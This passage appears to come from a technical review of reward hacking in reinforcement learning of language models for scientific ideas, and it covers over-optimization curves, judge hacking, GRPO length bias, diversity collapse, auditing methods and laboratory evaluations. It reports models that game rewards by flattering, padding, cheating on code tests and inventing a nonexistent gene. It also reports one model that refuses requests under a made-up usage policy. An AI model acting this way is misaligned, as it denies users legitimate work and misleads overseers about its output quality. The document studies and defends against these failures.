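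It helps to log length separately for outputs above and below their group's average reward, because length can grow for different reasons in the two sets. Diversity also needs two measurements, one among outputs for the same prompt and one across prompts.

Finally, people should read some of the outputs. If 5% of outputs use a trick, a random sample of 60 will contain at least one example of it about 95% of the time. People should also check the highest-scoring outputs separately, because researchers found the placeholder hack that way.

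### From symptom to repair

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward rises while the held-out score falls | The policy exploits the training judge's errors | Have a stronger judge or an expert regrade the items that recently began to pass | Return to the best checkpoint and use a better judge |
| Both scores rise, but readers see worse work | The graders share a blind spot, or the rubric omits something | Ask experts to compare old and new outputs without the rubric | Add the missing requirement, as a program if possible |
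| Low-reward outputs get longer | GRPO divides by length | Train briefly without that division | Dr. GRPO |
| High-reward outputs get longer | The judge rewards coverage or padding | Pad an output with empty text and score it again | A length cap, or items that penalize irrelevant content |
| Different prompts get the same idea | Diversity collapse | Count distinct ideas across prompts | A KL penalty, starting from an earlier checkpoint |
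| The reward jumps suddenly | The policy has found a loophole | Read top-scoring outputs from before and after the jump | Fix the scorer and resume from before the jump |
| Accuracy rises on random samples but not on the policy's most likely answer | The policy has only become more consistent | Score the most likely answer at each checkpoint | None, but don't count it as improvement |

### The over-optimization curve

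The standard description of how true quality changes during training comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and used most of them to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's true score.

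They measured the policy's distance from its starting point as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly its flaws reduce quality. The score peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d^*$. The gain falls to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

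With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the true score peaks at 1.79 when the divergence is about 20. It falls to 1.40 at a divergence of 60 and to zero at about 148. The proxy's score can keep rising throughout.

Choosing the best of $n$ outputs without any training gives a slightly different curve, $R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$. Gao and colleagues proposed this curve from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000.

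Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did only slightly better than guessing. A larger policy started out better and gained less, but its quality peaked at nearly the same distance from its starting point. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the true score at any given distance, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

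The formula also suggests why fresh labels help. If training covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true score ends up $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single round. This assumes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and distances add up across rounds. LM2LM applies a similar idea when it pauses for new experiments.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the amount of preference data. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a proxy's overall accuracy matters less than its accuracy among the best outputs, because training pushes the policy toward those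 outputs.

### Judges and rubrics

With rubric rewards, *Rubric Dropout* found the same rise and fall. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. *MetaRubric* (2026) also found that the reward rose while answers satisfied less of the rubric. Its judge sometimes gave high scores on rubric items that the answer didn't address.

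The initial rise isn't guaranteed. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics with LLM judges that didn't see the correct answers. In 12 combinations of policy and judge, accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 0.04 on average, and with weak judges it fell. In the worst case, the judge ended up accepting every answer while accuracy dropped from 33% to 2%. Early stopping can preserve hardly any improvement in such a run. When the reward instead depended on matching the correct answer, the larger policy gained about 5 points. The smaller one showed no clear gain even then, so the judges can't be the only cause of its flat results.

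The choice of judge affected how far the hacking went. These figures are for the smaller policy:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% |

The last two looked equally good beforehand but held up differently, so a test before training is only a rough guide.

Wang also found that accuracy on the training samples rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, but this was a misleading sign of progress. In the four that Wang examined, accuracy rose mostly because the policy's random samples had moved closer to what was already its most likely answer, and that answer was right about as often as before.

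Even a strong held-out grader can give high scores to reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, the training judge's scores and the gold-standard scores diverged, as usual. When the judges reasoned first, the gold-standard score rose too, but the trained model had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and add an assessment praising the refusal. This happened even though the judges' instructions included a rule against manipulative outputs.

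The training judge had been trained using the gold standard, so the two probably shared weaknesses. But the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. With it, an 8-billion-parameter model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. A person reading a few of the outputs would have noticed the trick immediately.

### Length bias in GRPO

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, which many people took as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, trace part of this growth to the algorithm. GRPO averages the training signal over an output's tokens, which divides the advantage by the output's length $|o_i|$. Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation. Leaving aside the limits on how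 far one update can go, the weight on each token is

$$\text{GRPO: } \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma\,|o_i|} \qquad\qquad \text{Dr. GRPO: } \frac{r_i - \mu}{L}$$

where $L$ is a constant, such as the maximum output length.

Suppose two of four explanations are right and two are wrong, and each pair has one explanation of 100 tokens and one of 400. Under GRPO, each token of the short wrong explanation gets a weight of −0.01, and each token of the long one gets −0.0025. Making a wrong explanation longer therefore reduces its penalty per token. Among the right explanations, the short one gets a larger positive weight per token. With Dr. GRPO and a limit of 1,000 tokens, every token gets +0.0005 in a right explanation and −0.0005 in a wrong one, whatever the length.

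In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, GRPO and Dr. GRPO both made answers longer while the reward was rising. When progress slowed, only GRPO's answers kept growing. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter without reducing accuracy. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation, finding that a method that trained on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than one that trained only on right ones.

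The other part of the correction, removing the division by the standard deviation, changes how much weight questions of different difficulty get. On very easy and very hard questions, GRPO gives only the rare outputs in a group larger advantages than outputs get on evenly balanced questions, although *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as true of the questions in general. If one of 16 answers is right, the absolute values of the advantages sum to 7.7, compared with 16 when eight are right. Without the division, the sums are 1.9 and 8. GRPO therefore gives the hard question about half the weight of the balanced one, and Dr. GRPO gives it about a quarter.

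Dr. GRPO can't help if the judge itself prefers long answers. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes Dr. GRPO and DAPO, a variant that gives every token in a batch equal weight, as only partial remedies.

### How Owkin's model came to propose one target

Owkin's *Unlocking the next era of therapeutic discovery* describes a case of diversity collapse in hypothesis generation. Owkin, a biotechnology company, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to propose targets for cancer drugs. Five LLM judges with web search scored each proposal on novelty, scientific rationale, druggability, clinical feasibility and likely revenue.

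After one pass through the training data, the model was proposing the same protein, CXCR4, for every type of cancer. GRPO compares only proposals for the same prompt, so it does not discourage repeating an answer across prompts. The collapse also tends to sustain itself, because once every proposal in a group names CXCR4, GRPO has no alternative to reinforce. The rewards then differ only because of wording and noise in the judges, and GRPO magnifies those differences.

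Owkin had followed the trend of leaving out the KL penalty. It then put the penalty back and reports that this preserved the variety of the original model.

The novelty judge caused a different problem. The model proposed treating liver cancer by targeting TREG3R and gave a plausible biological rationale. The judge scored the proposal high on novelty, but no such gene exists. Owkin added a program that looks up each target in gene tables and checks that the proposal answers the question. A proposal that fails gets a reward of 0 before any judge sees it. The program can't detect a false rationale for a real gene.

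The average reward on held-out questions rose from 0.47 to 0.63 after 60 steps, which took three hours on two GPUs. GPT-5 scored 0.57. Training optimized the same kind of score, so the increase doesn't show that the targets were better. Owkin also doesn't report diversity before and after the change. Its account is good evidence that the collapse happens, but weaker evidence of how much the penalty helped.

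### Training a model to find the hacks

Developers can also look for exploits deliberately. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two models against a fixed reward model. The Hacker is trained to get high rewards while avoiding detection. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability $A$ that an output is genuinely good.

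The Auditor needs examples of hacks. For each prompt, the researchers have one answer that people preferred and one that they rejected. The step from the rejected answer to the preferred one gives a direction in the reward model's activations. They then score each Hacker output by

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

where $C$ measures how closely the output follows that direction and $G$ measures how far its reward exceeds the preferred answer's. An output with $G = 1.5$ scores 1.2 if $C$ is 0.2, but only 0.15 if $C$ is 0.9. The high scorers serve as examples of hacks.

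When a new policy is trained, its reward is multiplied by $A^\gamma$, where $A$ is the Auditor's score for the output and $\gamma$ sets how strongly a low score reduces the reward. In a test on 1,000 high-reward outputs, half of them hacks, the reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for genuine outputs and 0.89 for hacks, while the Auditor's averaged 0.89 and 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, a reward of 0.9 would fall to 0.71 at the Auditor's average score for genuine outputs and to 0.04 at its average for hacks.

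Error rates were between 4.4% and 8.6%. Rates that low would imply that the Auditor ranks a genuine output above a hack at least 85% of the time, but it did so only 82% of the time on average. The two results therefore probably come from different sets of outputs, and the detection rate in a new setting is hard to predict.

Auditors trained on either flattery or padding recognized the other fairly well, but did little better than guessing at detecting cheating in programming tasks. None of the tests involved science. The method also needs access to a reward model's activations, so it can't be used when the reward comes from a program or a commercial judge model.

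### Hacks written in plain words

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, search for hacks by changing the policy's instructions and leaving its parameters fixed. They use GEPA, a program in which a strong language model repeatedly looks at sample outputs and their rewards, then proposes new instructions. GEPA keeps the instructions that raise the reward, so any trick that works tends to end up written in them, where a person can read it.

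One of their three tasks was to link two words through a chain of common phrases and list possible flaws in the answer. The grader read the whole response, so a policy could get a higher reward by not listing the flaws. A policy that writes research plans could exploit a judge in the same way by leaving out the plans' limitations.

When models hacked often, a monitor that read the optimized instructions caught the hack more consistently than one that read the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning. The language model that made these decisions agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Deleting the offending instructions reduced hacking and improved true performance.

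The search needed 20 to 160 times fewer calls to the policy than reinforcement learning did, so a developer could run it before training. For a judge that favors specific figures, the search might produce an instruction such as "always state a root temperature". But finding no hacks doesn't prove that the reward is safe. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions matched reinforcement learning, so training can find exploits that the search misses. In most of the experiments, the rewriting model was also told to look for hacks. The instructions that the search produces may leave out bad behavior that the policy already shows, and a few caused hacking only indirectly.

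### What each repair costs

A successful repair can lower the training reward, so a developer who compares only training rewards may reject it. *STAR-GRPO* (2026), which reduces the influence of rewards it estimates to be unreliable, had a training score of 0.549, compared with 0.564 for ordinary GRPO. Its score from an independent judge was higher, at 0.317 compared with 0.271.

Beigi and colleagues compared several repairs on Llama-3.1-8B:

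| Training method | Flattery rate | Helpfulness | Cheating on code | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| No repair | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
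| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The KL penalty reduced both hacking and useful learning, as it did when Goel and colleagues trained models to write research plans. It makes the most sense when the problem is too little diversity.

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, so scoring takes several times as much compute. Averaging can't remove errors that the models share, and in this comparison most of the cheating remained with the ensemble.

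Length penalties take little compute but can dominate the training signal. Suppose four wrong explanations each earn 0, minus length penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. GRPO gives the shortest an advantage of +1.34, the same as it would give the clear winner of a four-way tournament. *EFRame* (2025) warns about this effect and uses simple right-or-wrong rewards where possible. Another option is to skip groups in which the main reward is tied.

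Rewriting the scorer closes one loophole at a time, and the policy may move to the next, as ether0 did when it went from peroxides to nitro groups. This can also happen with a stronger judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues used one, their policy exploited what the rubric left out. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Rubric items that penalize errors and irrelevant content would address this directly, but no one can list every fault in advance. Strong judges also take a lot of compute. Liu, Yu and colleagues used as many GPUs to run their reasoning judges as to train the policy.

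Scoring each reasoning step gives the policy more detailed feedback but creates more places for errors. Liu, Xu and colleagues find in their survey that these step-level rewards can lead to severe reward hacking in reinforcement learning because they are noisier.

Randomly dropping rubric items requires no extra calls to the judge. Dropping half the items at each step raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 2 points on medical questions and 7 points on science questions. Dropping similar items together worked even better, because a near-duplicate left in the rubric can keep rewarding the same trick. Giving more weight to the items that best separated the outputs in a group made hacking slightly worse, perhaps because those were the items the policy was learning to game.

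Dropout mostly helps when a run goes on too long. The medical runs with and without it performed almost equally well at their best checkpoints (31.5% and 31.2%), so a developer who stops at the peak gains little from it. Early stopping needs only saved checkpoints and a held-out grader, but it can't fix a fault that grows from the first step, such as the needless complexity of the research plans. It also fails if the policy has learned to exploit the grader used to decide when to stop.

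## Measuring whether the trained model proposes better science

A model can earn a higher reward after training without proposing better science. Even a win under a second LLM judge may not reflect improvement, since judges often accept the same convincing mistakes. Research ideas are also hard to judge because nobody has done the experiment yet, so the judge has to predict how it would turn out.

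Human experts who read a proposal also have to guess at its quality. The tests below run roughly from cheapest and weakest to most expensive and strongest.

| Test | Typical cost | What it can show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind expert comparison | About an hour per comparison | Specialists find the trained model's ideas more promising | Experts guess at results and may recognize a model's style |
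| Comparison with results published after training | Little labor, but months of waiting | The model anticipates what researchers will try or find | The model may have seen the papers, and failures often go unpublished |
| Carrying out the ideas | From minutes of computing to 100 hours of work per idea | The ideas work | Bad code can sink a good idea, and samples are small |
| Independent laboratory confirmation | Weeks to months per round | The effect is real and doesn't depend on the developer | Developers may report only successes, and a result in cells may fail in patients |

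### Expert opinion and later papers

The 225-hour comparison of research plans was a test of the first kind. Such tests are hard to blind. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals from LLM agents with human papers, and reviewers flagged 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers as AI-generated. Their opinion of AI could then affect their ratings. The problem is smaller when a developer compares a model with its own earlier version, but training can also give the model a recognizable style, such as adding extra detail.

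*IdeaTaste* also used the second test, checking whether the agents' ideas matched later human papers. Four of its six models may have seen the 2026 papers in training, but the other two matched more human ideas (about 26% of the human level, compared with 14%), so memory doesn't seem to have helped much. A match is weak evidence of quality, though. Proposals with and without a human counterpart trailed the papers by the same 11 points in overall rating. The unmatched proposals did worse only on execution, where they trailed by 15 points, compared with 8 for the matched ones.

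A developer can learn more from later papers by having the model make a specific prediction, with a probability, and scoring it when the result appears. This measures whether the model can predict the outcomes of other people's experiments, but a model could do that well and still propose dull experiments of its own.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to turn ideas for new ways of prompting language models into finished projects. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning who had written it. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a four-page paper. They could change experimental details but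 not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code.

An earlier study had already collected ratings of the same ideas as proposals, so each idea has a score from before and after execution:

| Rating (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
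| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four ratings before execution and lower on all four afterward. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every rating, so the finding that they lost their lead is solid. The finding that they fell behind is not solid, because the differences after execution could be due to chance when each idea counts once. Most of those differences are statistically significant when every review counts separately, but four or five reviews of one project aren't independent evidence.

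The human ideas are the control. They also lost 0.63 points overall, so the second set of reviewers was probably stricter in general, and only the loss beyond that needs explaining.

Part of the explanation is that reviewers of a proposal tend to assume the method will work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results and also noticed missing baselines and high computing requirements. Some AI proposals weren't feasible as written. Six called for human raters, whom the researchers replaced with automatic scoring, and one relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. Leaving out the six ideas that called for human raters didn't change the conclusions. The researchers also spent less time on AI ideas than on human ones (94 hours against 113), although reviewers rated the code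 equally good.

The correlations are as worrying as the averages for anyone who uses expert ratings as a reward. Overall scores before and after execution had a correlation of −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. With about 20 ideas in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but it found no evidence that the ratings predicted which ideas would work.

These results concern a 2024 model and one narrow kind of research, and the size of the gap for today's models is unknown. Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat with newer models, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) still takes its execution figures from the original. The closest study is *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), which compared AI-generated economics research with human work. The AI research scored 2.23 standard deviations lower on idea quality and 0.90 lower on execution.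 AI systems also carried out the research in that study, so it can't show what capable people would have done with the ideas.

### Hypotheses whose truth is already on file

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, avoided having to run experiments by using existing results. NAS-Bench-201 and HPOBench are public tables of machine-learning results covering every design or setting in a limited range. Each hypothesis is a claim that one change to a network helps more, or less, when another part has a certain setting, and a program can check the claim against the tables. On NAS-Bench-201, 198 of the 1,740 possible hypotheses are true, so a random guess is right 11% of the time.

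To measure surprise, Yang and Shi had a panel of other language models estimate the probability of every possible hypothesis without seeing the tables. They then calibrated those estimates against the truth and scored each run by

$$R = \sum_h (T_h - \pi_h)$$

where $T_h$ is 1 if hypothesis $h$ is true and 0 if not, and $\pi_h$ is the panel's calibrated probability. $R$ is therefore the number of true hypotheses beyond what the panel expected.

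The study was pre-registered, meaning that Yang and Shi wrote down their criteria before running each stage. The main prediction concerned a procedure that had stood out among 19 earlier evaluations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafts 30 hypotheses, and a second call keeps the ten that it believes but expects other models to doubt. Yang and Shi predicted that this would raise $R$ compared with simply asking for ten hypotheses, while keeping the share of true ones at least 0.8 times as high. Over 24 runs of each kind on NAS-Bench-201, the averages were as follows (the panel's expectation follows from the other two numbers):

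| Procedure | True, out of 10 | Panel expected | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for ten | 7.9 | 6.8 | 1.10 |
| Draft 30, keep ten | 8.3 | 5.4 | 2.87 |

The prediction held. The number of true hypotheses barely rose, so most of the gain came from choosing ones that the panel doubted. Keeping ten of the 30 hypotheses at random gave an $R$ of only 1.32, so drafting more was not enough.

The 24 runs are weaker evidence than their number suggests because the model often repeated hypotheses. The 240 hypotheses it kept included only 93 different ones, and without the ten that contributed most, the gain over asking for ten hypotheses almost vanished. The gain was also not clearly above zero when Yang and Shi measured surprise against Sonnet's own estimates instead of the panel's. They confirmed the procedure with one model on one benchmark, and a hypothesis that surprises a panel of language models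 may not surprise an expert.

Yang and Shi had an optimizer rewrite the instructions for generating hypotheses to raise an LLM judge's ratings of novelty and quality. A second prediction was that the ratings would rise and the share of true hypotheses would fall. Both happened for all three generating models on both benchmarks, wherever the judge had scored the runs. The share of true hypotheses fell by 46–68%. For GPT-6 Astra on NAS-Bench-201, it dropped from 69% to 26% while the judge's score rose from 8.0 to 8.6 out of 20. The new instructions banned two kinds of hypothesis that experts would supposedly find obvious, and these were the kinds most often true.

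A second judge rated the new hypotheses higher on novelty but lower on quality, so its total score stayed level or rose slightly. A developer who checked only that total would have concluded that nothing had gone wrong. This evidence comes from one set of instructions from one optimization run, which changed a prompt rather than a model's parameters, but reinforcement learning against the same judge would push the model in the same direction.

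The study also shows that pre-registration, which stops researchers from adjusting an analysis to suit the data, can't correct a flawed measure. At first, Yang and Shi asked the panel only how likely a change was to have a larger effect. They counted the remaining probability, including the chance of no difference, as the probability of a smaller effect. As a result, no true hypothesis about a smaller effect counted as surprising for the Claude models. Three pre-registered stages confirmed that letting these models see experimental data raised surprise, but the finding disappeared once the measure was corrected.

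### Co-Scientist and Robin in the laboratory

King (2026) remarks in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that experiments can be noisy and hard to interpret, but the physical world isn't trying to deceive the scientist. An experiment's result also doesn't depend on how well the abstract is written. Laboratory experiments are therefore the strongest test, provided that readers know how many hypotheses were tested and who picked them.

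On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two systems with laboratory results. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents, built on Google's Gemini 2.0, that propose, debate and rank hypotheses. The preprint *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) had described the other system a year earlier. That system, from FutureHouse, the maker of ether0, links agents that search the literature and analyze data.

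Neither system was trained on the rewards discussed so far. Co-Scientist improves by adding feedback to its agents' prompts, without fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. *Put the Lab in the Loop* reports that Robin coordinates existing models, mainly OpenAI's o4-mini, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. The two systems' results show what confirmation involves, but they aren't evidence that training on any reward produces better hypotheses.

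| Search | Tested | Who chose them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist: existing drugs for leukemia | 5 | Oncologists, from 30 top-ranked candidates | 3 reduced the survival of leukemia cells |
| Co-Scientist: leukemia drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence | 3 | Experts, from the top of the list | 1 did |
| Co-Scientist: liver fibrosis | 3 | Experts, from top-ranked hypotheses | 2 reduced fibrosis in lab-grown liver tissue |
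| Robin: an eye disease, first round | 5 | An LLM judge's ranking of 30 | Y-27632 worked |
| Robin: second round | 10 | Researchers, from a new list | Ripasudil worked best |

Four of the eight single drugs tested for leukemia worked. With so few tests, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The result also reflects both Co-Scientist and the experts, who made the final choice of drugs. Measuring what Co-Scientist added would require knowing how often drugs succeed when oncologists choose without it.

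The individual successes also need a closer look. KIRA6, the one hit among the drugs without earlier evidence, inhibited one line of leukemia cells at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for a non-leukemia control. But two other leukemia lines required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to affect them would have inhibited the control cells more. Binimetinib was potent in most of the leukemia lines, but it had already shown limited benefit in a trial in patients whose leukemia had resisted treatment or returned. Gottweis and colleagues propose it for a different group of patients and describe the cell experiments as a viability check. For liver fibrosis, *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* also calls for scientists to review such hypotheses carefully.

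Co-Scientist also passed a test of the second kind. Researchers asked it how certain pieces of mobile DNA spread among bacterial species, which they had already worked out but not yet published. Its top-ranked hypothesis, that the DNA borrows tails from different viruses, matched their answer. It is unlikely to have copied this from a published paper. However, the test was a single question, chosen by people who already knew the answer.

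Robin looked for drugs against dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, by testing whether they help retinal cells clear away debris. Its literature search had found a paper in which the first hit, Y-27632, had a similar effect in such cells. Ripasudil, an approved glaucoma drug of the same class, performed best in the second round. It is unclear how many drugs were tested, because the preprint lists five in the first round, while Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) say in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that FutureHouse tested ten.

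The size of the effect depended on who analyzed the data. In the preprint, ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold according to Robin's own analysis, but 1.75-fold according to a human analysis of the same experiment. *Put the Lab in the Loop* gives 1.89-fold for the later version of Robin's analysis. Analysis software can exaggerate the result of a real experiment, so someone other than the system under test should analyze the raw data.

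Neither case is fully independent confirmation, because FutureHouse tested its own system's proposals and Google worked with the laboratories that tested Co-Scientist's. Rodriques and colleagues report further validation of Robin's work in primary human cells, but Nature Asia notes that any treatment would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

### A minimal evaluation

To find out whether a reward worked, a developer should compare the model's proposals before and after training, using research goals excluded from training. The developer should write down the criteria for judging the proposals before anyone sees the results.

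**Sample size.** Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. About 50 goals are enough if experts prefer the trained model's idea 70% of the time, but about 200 are needed if they prefer it 60% of the time. Reaching an adequate sample is harder when the ideas must be carried out. The execution study, with 43 projects, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more between the two groups. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 128 projects, or 13,000 hours of work at the same pace. In a laboratory, showing that training raised the hit rate from 10% to 30% would take about 60 candidates from each model. Unless a computer can execute the ideas automatically, most developers will have to compare many ideas without executing them and carry out only a random subset. Sample size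 should be counted in ideas, however many reviewers score each one.

Experts should judge the ideas without knowing which model wrote them. Both models should write to the same template and word limit, so that experts don't reward the longer text. A third model can rewrite the ideas in a neutral style, if someone checks that it adds and removes nothing. The experts should also guess which idea came from the trained model. If they guess right much more often than half the time, the blinding has failed, and researchers should report this.

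Each model should get the same number of drafts, searches and tokens. In Yang and Shi's tests, GPT-6 Astra proposed better hypotheses after reading the results of 100 small experiments than when it proposed ten hypotheses directly. But on HPOBench, a single request for 40 hypotheses did just as well with about two thirds as many tokens. Without that comparison, the improvement would have been attributed to the experiments, even though extra computing could produce it without them.

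Training can raise the average quality of a model's ideas without improving its best idea. To check for this, the developer can draw eight ideas per goal from each model, then evaluate one picked at random and one picked by a fixed rule. The random picks measure average quality, and the rule's picks measure the quality a scientist would get from the system. The developer has to set the rule before seeing the results, since the best of eight chosen in hindsight always looks good.

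An idea that nobody can carry out should stay in the count with the lowest score, because leaving such ideas out favors whichever model produces more of them. In the execution study, 66 people started and 43 finished. Nearly all the others left for personal reasons, but the researchers excluded one idea because it was too vague to execute. Lists of successes also leave out failures. *Kosmos* (2025) highlights seven discoveries by an AI research system, but nobody can calculate a success rate from them. Its other headline figure is more useful, since independent scientists checked statements from the system's reports and found 79.4% of them accurate.
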